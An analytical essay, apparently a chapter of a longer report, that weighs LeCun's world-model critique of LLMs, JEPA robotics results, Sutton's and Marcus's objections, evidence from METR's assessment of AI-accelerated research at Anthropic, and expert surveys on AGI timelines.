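In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the rules never change and the player sees every square exactly. Real places such as kitchens and roads are less orderly, and Yann LeCun thinks LLMs will never understand them well enough to match human intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, a Paris company that is developing world models. A world model is an AI system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions.

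LeCun made his case in September 2026 in a talk at ECCV, a large computer-vision conference. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲：「预测像素」是伪命题，JEPA 也并非凭空而来* has an edited transcript. The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-level intelligence requires knowledge of how the physical world behaves, and text carries too little of it.
2. Predicting the next symbol suits language, which has a limited vocabulary. It doesn't suit video or sensor readings, which are continuous, noisy and full of details that nobody could predict.
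3. To plan, a system must predict what each possible action would lead to, and LLMs have no reliable learned model for this.
4. LLMs alone will therefore not reach human-level intelligence, and researchers should work on world models instead.

LeCun accepts that LLMs are good at mathematics and programming. According to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), he said in October that today's AI only replays what people already know, except in those two fields. The proofs of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence against him than against critics who thought LLMs could produce nothing new.

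### How much data a four-year-old has seen

LeCun supports the premise about text with a calculation, set out in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Developers train a large LLM on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens come to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which makes 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in about as much data by sight alone as the training text of the largest LLMs contains.

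In 2024 he put the child much further ahead, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*:

| | 2024 version | Recent version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 90 terabytes |
| Sight, per second | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Sight, by age four | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
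| Child's data divided by the LLM's | 58 | 1.3 |

The amount of text in LeCun's comparison grew 4.5-fold, and he cut his estimate of the data carried by the optic nerves tenfold. The ratio of visual data to text fell by a factor of 45, but his conclusion stayed the same, so it probably never depended on the ratio. On the same assumptions, Epoch AI's estimated stock of public text, 300 trillion tokens, would come to 900 terabytes, which a person would need about 31 years to see.

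Bytes are also a poor measure of information. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes by this count and learns almost nothing. LeCun answers, in a copy of the argument in Le's *Model Distillation* (2025), that redundancy helps because a system that learns by prediction needs patterns that repeat. It does need them, since nobody can learn from pure noise. But a child learns much less from the thousandth repetition than from the first, so the total still doesn't show how much the child has learned.

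People who are blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes and still reach full human intelligence, so a person can learn how the world works from far less data than LeCun's calculation suggests. This fits Chollet's emphasis on learning efficiency better than the claim that LLMs lack data. Their example doesn't show that text alone is enough, because blind people still touch and move things.

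The premise is also out of date as a description of LLMs, because the leading models now train on images and video as well as text. LeCun conceded this in Seoul in October. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) reports that he said LLMs learn effectively from text, images and video, but still don't reliably understand cause and effect in the physical world. If so, the problem is how they learn from video, which his other two premises address.

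### How JEPA predicts

An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary has only about 100,000 or 200,000 entries. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions. A model could instead output a single frame, but if it is trained to minimise its average error, it will blend the possibilities. When a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, such a model shows a faint ball on both sides.

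Video generators avoid the blur by producing one possible future at a time. Google's Genie 3 makes photorealistic worlds this way, but Transformer notes that AI agents can stay in them for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, another company in the field, has said such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and predicts the next embedding without ever drawing the next frame. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a compact version of what the training minimises, averaged over the data:

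‖P(E(o<sub>k</sub>), g(a<sub>k</sub>)) − E(o<sub>k+1</sub>)‖² + λR(E)

Here o<sub>k</sub> is what the robot observes at step k, and a<sub>k</sub> is the action it takes. The encoder E turns observations into embeddings, and g does the same for actions. The predictor P uses both embeddings to predict the next observation's embedding. The first term is the squared distance between that prediction and the embedding of what the robot observes next.

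Suppose a robot's camera shows a cup on a table and leaves moving outside a window. A system that predicts pixels has to predict how every leaf moves, while a JEPA can omit the leaves from its embeddings and keep the position of the cup, which depends on what the robot does.

The encoder could also leave out everything by giving every scene the same embedding. The predictor would then always be right and the first term would be zero, a failure researchers call collapse. The second term prevents this because R penalises embeddings that vary too little, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An LLM can't reduce its loss this way because its target, the next token in the text, is fixed, whereas a JEPA learns the embeddings it has to predict.

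*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the central idea. In its tests, predicting embeddings worked better when observations were unpredictable. But unpredictable details can matter a great deal. A driver can't foresee whether a child will run into the road, and a system that ignored the child for that reason would be dangerous. A JEPA that keeps the child in its embeddings but predicts only one future still has the ball problem, in a more abstract form. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes an extra variable that lets a JEPA represent several futures, but some of the most advanced versions don't use one.

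### Results on robots, and AMI Labs

RoboJEPA, which Meta published in October 2026, is such a version. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on video from 12 kinds of robot. To use one, they give it a picture of the finished task, and it searches for a way to get there:

1. The encoder turns the picture into a goal embedding.
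2. The planner samples many sequences of actions, and the predictor works out where each would lead.
3. The planner keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, samples more like them, and repeats.
4. The robot carries out the start of the best plan, looks again and plans again.

Planning with embeddings is much faster than planning with pictures. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), an earlier JEPA from Meta took about 16 seconds per action, while a method that generated pixels took about four minutes. RoboJEPA still needs several seconds on a cluster of graphics chips.

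The table gives success rates on a real robot arm. The two π models are closely related to LLMs. They are vision-language-action models, which developers usually build by further training a model of language and images to output robot movements.

| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π<sub>0</sub>-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
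| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA did better on the two easier tasks, while the π models, which are related to LLMs, did better on the hardest. Zholus and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, because the π models received their goals as text and had extra training on data from this kind of robot. They suspect that the π models failed at lifting because verbs like "lift" are rare in that data. On these figures, neither approach is close to matching a ten-year-old clearing a table, one of LeCun's favourite comparisons.

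Larger RoboJEPA models performed better, and models learned harder tasks as training compute grew. In simulation, they learned to move a robot arm at about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, to reach around an obstacle at 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup>, and to push an object towards a target at about 10<sup>22</sup>. The largest training run used about a thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that served as a yardstick for frontier LLMs, but the team's scaling law suggests that its models had nearly reached the lowest error possible with their data and training method. By that formula, ten times the compute would reduce the error on recordings of real robots by only about 2%. Training on longer predictions lowered this minimum error, so better methods can still help.

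LeCun's arithmetic also counts against JEPA. RoboJEPA trained on 15,000 hours of robot video, almost as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. Its encoder comes from the V-JEPA 2 family, and Meta pretrained the original V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. If visual data were what LLMs lacked, these models should be far more capable than they are. A child chooses where to look and what to touch, and that may matter more than the amount of data.

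AMI Labs, LeCun's startup, has money and time to test his argument. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that in June it had about a dozen employees and no product. Its first partner, Nabla, makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that commercial uses could take years, according to heise online's *World model instead of LLM*. In October the company was still developing its models, according to Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

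That month Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, proposed combining world models, which predict consequences, with vision-language-action models, which quickly choose a movement. 김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that Garrido cited research in which robots succeeded at 70% of tasks. The success of such a combination would not clearly support either side, since it might include a descendant of an LLM as well as the world model that LeCun says LLMs lack.

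### Whether LLMs can predict consequences

Tech Times quotes LeCun as saying that LLMs "can't predict the consequences of their actions". That is too strong for software agents in 2026, which routinely predict what a change to a program will do before making it. In Zeng and colleagues' ARC-AGI-3 system, Claude models wrote programs and used them to plan. Those programs are world models in LeCun's sense, although they consist of code and Claude wrote them while playing.

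It is less clear how well an LLM models the world internally. Transformer describes two experiments that suggest different answers. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the board, and it used that representation to choose moves. In a later study, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map researchers recovered from them was full of impossible routes.

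So a model can predict very well and still represent the underlying system poorly. This supports LeCun's premise about planning where the world is continuous and only partly visible. It gives much less reason to expect failure in programming, mathematics or office work, where an agent can often try an action and check the result.

### Driverless cars

LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of recordings have not built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager would cover 600 miles in that time. Waymo's software has practised over billions of simulated miles, according to Transformer, more than a million times as many.

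The comparison leaves out the 17 years the teenager spent seeing and moving before the first lesson. LeCun would say that this supports his argument, because people learn a world model in those years. The comparison also leaves out how well each learns to drive. Hardly anyone with 20 hours of practice drives as well as Waymo's driverless cars, which give more than half a million rides a week and, according to the company's own published analyses, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

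Unusual situations are still a problem for self-driving cars. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. A new driver would probably understand such a roadblock without having seen one before, so this is the kind of failure to expect if LeCun is right.

Waymo's system is not a general-purpose LLM, so its safety record and mistakes can't establish what LLMs can do. But it shows that a machine can learn extremely inefficiently and still do a valuable job better than most people. Such learning might be enough for AGI under OpenAI's economic definition if developers could afford the training for most jobs. Under Hassabis's definition, which includes physical skill, the limitations of current robots are a serious obstacle for every approach.

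### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects mainly to the way LLMs learn. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an LLM learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. A model trained on thousands of recipes can continue one convincingly, but if somebody follows the recipe and the cake burns, the model gets no feedback. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, which Sutton regards as the basis of intelligence.

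The best reply is that LLMs are no longer trained only by pretraining. During RL, an agent whose program fails its tests learns from a consequence of its own action. Imitation also helps RL by giving it a starting model that sometimes succeeds. A model learns nothing from a task through RL if every attempt fails, and a network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular 20-token program on average once in 10<sup>100</sup> attempts.

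AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, is the best evidence that a system can learn without imitation. It learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, without studying any human games. But even random play sometimes produces a winner in chess, so the program had results to learn from before it could play well. Most jobs don't provide a score so easily. David Silver, who led that work and studied under Sutton, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence through experience alone. Transformer reports that the company has no product yet.

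The reply answers only part of Sutton's objection. LLMs learn from consequences only in training environments that developers have prepared, and this learning stops when the model is deployed, which is again the problem of continual learning.

### Marcus and symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and facts that a program can apply exactly. A network learns from examples and becomes less reliable the more a case differs from them, whereas a rule for long multiplication works equally well on numbers nobody has multiplied before. Marcus therefore expects AGI to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

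LLMs already do much of this. An agent can multiply two long numbers by writing and running a short program, and the agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof relied on a proof checker. Marcus sees such tools as vindicating his view, with some justification, but they also count as refinement in the broad sense. The remaining disagreement is over whether a model also needs symbols inside it.

Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net, which always has some small holes however tightly it is woven, and that truly new ideas require concepts that can change after training. His company, Unreasonable Labs, asked its system to design a sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. When two Transformer journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an LLM, it produced something similar, so this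 example doesn't show that the problem required anything beyond an LLM.

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus all doubt that LLMs are enough, but they disagree about the remedy. Sutton argues in his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that use more computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Marcus recommends nearly the opposite. Their shared doubt is some evidence that LLMs are missing something, but much weaker evidence for any one account of what is missing.

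### From "not enough" to "far off"

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if LLMs can't become AGI, AGI isn't necessarily decades away. He uses his rule that a state of affairs will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, dates from 2017, so by this rule the median wait for another advance of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years.

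He then argues that a new method wouldn't have to start small. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. If LLMs stop improving, laboratories will try the alternatives they already know about, and progress will continue from roughly where it stopped.

The rule supports less optimism than the 25% figures suggest, because its upper tail is just as large:

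| Size of advance needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

By this rule, the next advance like the transformer is as likely to take more than 27 years as less than three. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. He thinks the next wait will be shorter because there are many more researchers now, which is reasonable but isn't part of the rule.

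The argument also depends on one advance being enough. If AGI needed two advances as large as the transformer, and researchers looked for both at once, the chance of having both within three years would be about 6%, assuming the two searches were independent. Together, LeCun, Sutton and Marcus name at least three things that may be missing.

The claim that scaling would simply resume is the weakest part, because it requires a method that can use the computers and data laboratories already have. World models may not be able to do that yet. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's versions are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and some companies pay people to film themselves doing housework because suitable video is so scarce. RoboJEPA is also close to the limit of its data. If JEPA were the missing paradigm, developers might have to spend years collecting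 recordings before they could make much use of their spare chips, and the new models would start far behind LLMs at programming and mathematics. A method that added continual learning to an existing LLM could spread much faster, because it would keep everything the LLM had already learned.

Alexander's reply therefore shows that "LLMs are not enough" doesn't by itself rule out AGI by the early 2030s. But it doesn't show that the missing advance would cause little delay. The delay depends on what the advance is and who is looking for it, and Alexander expects the search to speed up once AI systems can help.

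## AI-assisted AI research at Anthropic

At Anthropic, AI systems already help a great deal with AI research. This creates a feedback loop, because better models do more of the research that leads to better models. If the loop is strong enough, the growth rate rises and an exponential forecast is too low.

### The feedback equation

Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much ability developers get from a fixed amount of computing power. A simple model of its growth is:

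growth rate of S = k × E<sup>λ</sup> / S<sup>β</sup>

E is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ reflects how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.55, doubling the effort makes progress 46% faster. The exponent β reflects how much harder progress becomes as S rises, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

As long as people do all the research, E depends mainly on hiring and on buying chips. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort rises in proportion to S, the growth rate becomes k × S<sup>λ−β</sup>. Growth is then slower than exponential if the ratio r = λ/β is below 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and faster than exponential if r is above 1. The table assumes that λ is 0.55 and that the first doubling of S takes 12 months.

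| β | r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 12 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 0.55 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.35 | 1.57 | 12 months | 7 months | 3.4 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. That can't happen, so the equation must fail at some point, but it might not fail until AI is far more capable than people.

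Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025, the research organisation Forethought used a central guess of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range is wide because nobody has good historical data on the inputs. Suppose that before AI helped much, the number of researchers doubled every year and the compute for experiments grew 2.5-fold. With the exponents in Tadepalli's model, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, their combined effect grew 2.2-fold a year. If that sustained a sixfold annual gain in software efficiency, β was about 0.44, and r for labour alone is 1.24. If the gain was threefold, β was 0.72 and r is 0.76. A factor-of-two error in one poorly measured quantity can therefore change the forecast from runaway growth to a gradual slowdown.

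### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also saw internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

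The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), at about 29 points a year instead of about 15. METR concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise the team.

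Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the 1.4 would be misleading.

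Lewis's objection applies here too, because the index can't show that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as one gained in 2024. METR's time horizon avoids that problem, but its doubling time hardly changed during 2026. The two measures don't necessarily conflict, because METR's graph covers every leading company and a trend fitted over a long period responds slowly to a recent change.

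METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks other factors contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. The return of pretraining gains is plausibly one of them.

Readers can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities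 and safety.

We therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than on its data. One reason to trust that judgement is that the finding wasn't what its staff had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI.)

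Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, but its public account was more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

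The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

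### What Anthropic's own figures measure

According to Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

The first figure shows who wrote the code, but not who decided what it should do or whether it worked. The second measures volume, and AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be. When code takes little effort to produce, people also ask for tests, charts and small tools they would never have written by hand.

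As a rough model, suppose coding and all other work contribute equally to research, so that output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of the other work. With the other work unchanged, 45 times as much code produces 6.7 times as much research if the average line is worth as much as it was in 2024, but only 2.1 times as much if it is worth a tenth of that. We can't tell from the filing which figure is closer.

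Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in September, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The method, as described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), has three steps:

1. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks in model development from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail.
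2. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
3. A separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

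The index measures how far AI has spread through the company's research, but it is weak evidence of how much faster that research has become. A task that Claude leads may take half as long as before or a hundredth as long, and the quarter of the work that is easiest to hand over may not be the most important. Another weakness is that Claude models rate Claude's contribution. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. That is possible, but the remaining tasks are probably harder to automate than those Claude already leads.

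Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such reports deserve little weight. METR (2026) found that a staff survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. People can also badly misjudge their own speed. In an experiment described in METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), experienced software developers thought AI tools were making them faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools than without. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so this result is not a guide to current productivity.

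### The bottleneck argument

The most common reason to doubt that the loop will run away is that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, 20 of them spent coding and 20 on everything else. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project takes 22 hours, and the researcher works 1.8 times as fast. If coding becomes instant, it still takes 20 hours, so the overall speed-up can never exceed two. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

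1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering.

A sceptic could argue that the twofold speedup METR found is exactly the limit in the example, so Anthropic may already have had most of the benefit of faster coding, and little more may follow.

The limit holds only if the other 20 hours stay the same and researchers keep doing the same projects in the same way. But AI is also starting to plan experiments, read results and write reports. If it halved those 20 hours as well, the project would be four times as fast. And when writing code takes almost no time, researchers can build and test five versions of an idea instead of spending days deciding which one to build.

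However, testing five versions takes five times as much compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more labour it would take to double the overall pace of AI progress. That progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which AI research doesn't speed up directly. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, doubling the overall pace requires efficiency to improve nearly three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, tripling the pace of efficiency gains through labour alone takes nine times as much labour (3<sup>2</sup>). Cotra estimates a range of roughly four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers have already used up many of the easier ideas.

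Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't produce a tenfold gain in labour, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating. Cotra compares the gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. The estimate is close to the staff's figure of 12, but this is weak support because the self-reports are so unreliable. If a tenfold gain in labour seems implausible, something besides labour may also have sped up.

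Tadepalli thinks that the compute used for experiments also grew faster. When researchers become more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute, because otherwise they would run out of ways to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth only in the compute used for training. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if experiment compute rose in proportion to labour. In the simplest version, labour and experiment compute both double, and so does the pace of software progress. Labour contributes 55% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale, so AI's share is 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

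How much of the acceleration to attribute to AI rather than compute is partly a matter of definition, because Anthropic would have had less use for the extra chips without AI to design and run the experiments. The distinction still matters for forecasting, since software can improve without new factories, whereas Anthropic has to compete with other companies for a limited supply of chips. If the acceleration needed a matching increase in compute, it will slow when the company can no longer buy chips fast enough.

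A second feedback loop could ease that limit for a while, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have sped up even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

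Research judgement may be the harder limit. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a week, and its best researchers choose ideas that work 10% of the time, which gives ten improvements. If AI suggests 10,000 ideas of which 1% would work, and nobody can tell which, the same 100 experiments produce one improvement. More ideas help only if researchers, or small tests that need little compute, can pick out the good ones. In April, Anthropic said its acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Epoch AI's autumn tests pointed to the same weakness.

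Machine-learning research has an advantage over most open-ended work because many of its results can be measured. If a new training method lowers the loss in a small run, a program can detect it within hours, and developers can use such results in RL to improve a model's judgement. This works less well for ideas that help only at large scale, because somebody has to choose which ones to try without evidence from small runs.

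*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also removed the details behind this finding. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. The remaining human work could therefore speed up next, or it could slow everything else down.

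### A step, a faster exponential or a runaway process

One doubling of pace could be the result of a one-off gain, a lasting move to a faster exponential, or the beginning of growth that keeps accelerating. On a capability index where steady exponential growth in the underlying inputs appears roughly as a straight line, these predict different gains over the next year:

| What happens next | AECI points gained, October 2026 to October 2027 |
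|---|---|
| The old pace returns after a one-off step | about 15 |
| The new pace continues | about 29 |
| The pace doubles again during the year | about 42 |

The case for a one-time jump is that Claude Mythos Preview, a new, larger kind of model, scored well above the earlier trend in April. Mowshowitz accepts that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and then continued at its old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make this harder to argue because they too are far above the old trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. If that is right, part of the doubling won't recur, but a substantial acceleration remains.

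The feedback equation gives another reason to doubt that AI's contribution rose in a single jump. If AI had made researchers several times more productive in late 2025 and then stopped improving, progress would have sped up at first, then gradually returned to its old rate as ideas became harder to find. Without a matching rise in other inputs, progress could stay at the faster pace for a year only if AI's contribution kept growing. So if METR is right about both the pace and the cause, the feedback loop is already operating.

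An operating loop need not run away. Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that simply extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires r to be above 1, or other inputs to make up the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the loop one link at a time:

- **From better models to more research labour.** Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour.
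- **From more labour to more research effort.** A doubling of pace rules out the strictest bottleneck views, on which extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute. It doesn't rule out compute becoming a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.
- **From more effort to better models.** Davidson now thinks this link is slightly stronger, since some of the recent gains, such as those from RL, came more easily than expected.

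Davidson concludes that accelerating growth has become more likely but "could go either way". The second update is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because Anthropic would then have avoided a compute bottleneck partly by buying more compute. Davidson also expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if the growth rate doesn't keep rising after that.

The evidence best supports the view that progress at Anthropic has really sped up, at least partly because of AI, and that the faster pace is likely to last for some time. A purely one-off step fits the evidence less well. A runaway process is a serious possibility, but one doubling of the pace is very little evidence for it. We would need to know whether the next doubling comes sooner or needs less additional help. Another year of data may not be enough to tell, because METR's confidence interval for the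 current pace, about 23 to 43 points a year, includes both a steady 29 and the 42 that a second doubling would bring.

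## Expert surveys and forecasts compared with what happened

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic, so many people rely on expert opinion instead. Sceptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Optimists reply that most forecasts with specific dates since then, including those by experts, have underestimated the speed of progress.

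### The AAAI survey

AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 respondents for a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the panel's reasons: AI systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory of events that people have. The panel also saw large gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. The objection about continuous learning has held up best, since an LLM's parameters still don't change in use. Agents can now finish some tasks that take a person a week, so the objection about long-term planning has held up worst.

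Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, gave a more basic reason in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He said that current methods train large circuits, which have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and that this leaves gaps. For example, he said, ordinary players can easily beat "superhuman" Go programs.

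The 76% is much weaker evidence against refinement in the broad sense than against scaling alone. Francesca Rossi, the AAAI president who led the study, argues in IBM's *Beyond big models* for "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger". Someone who agrees with her could answer "unlikely" and still expect an LLM with better training, tools and memory to reach AGI. But we don't know whether respondents took "current AI approaches" to include reinforcement learning and everything else in use at the time.

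It is also unclear how many people the 76% is based on. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, with about 55% choosing reasoning and 31% choosing AI with a physical body. If the share who chose AGI was between those two, the 76% is out of roughly 150 to 260 people.

The timing matters more, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were just appearing, and few respondents could have had much experience with them. Russell told Live Science that gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". Some respondents pointed out that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, still had not appeared.

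No later survey of comparable size seems to have repeated the question. The closest substitutes ask when AI will reach some level, but not how. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. It gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap probably has more to do with how the questions were worded than with anything researchers know about AI.

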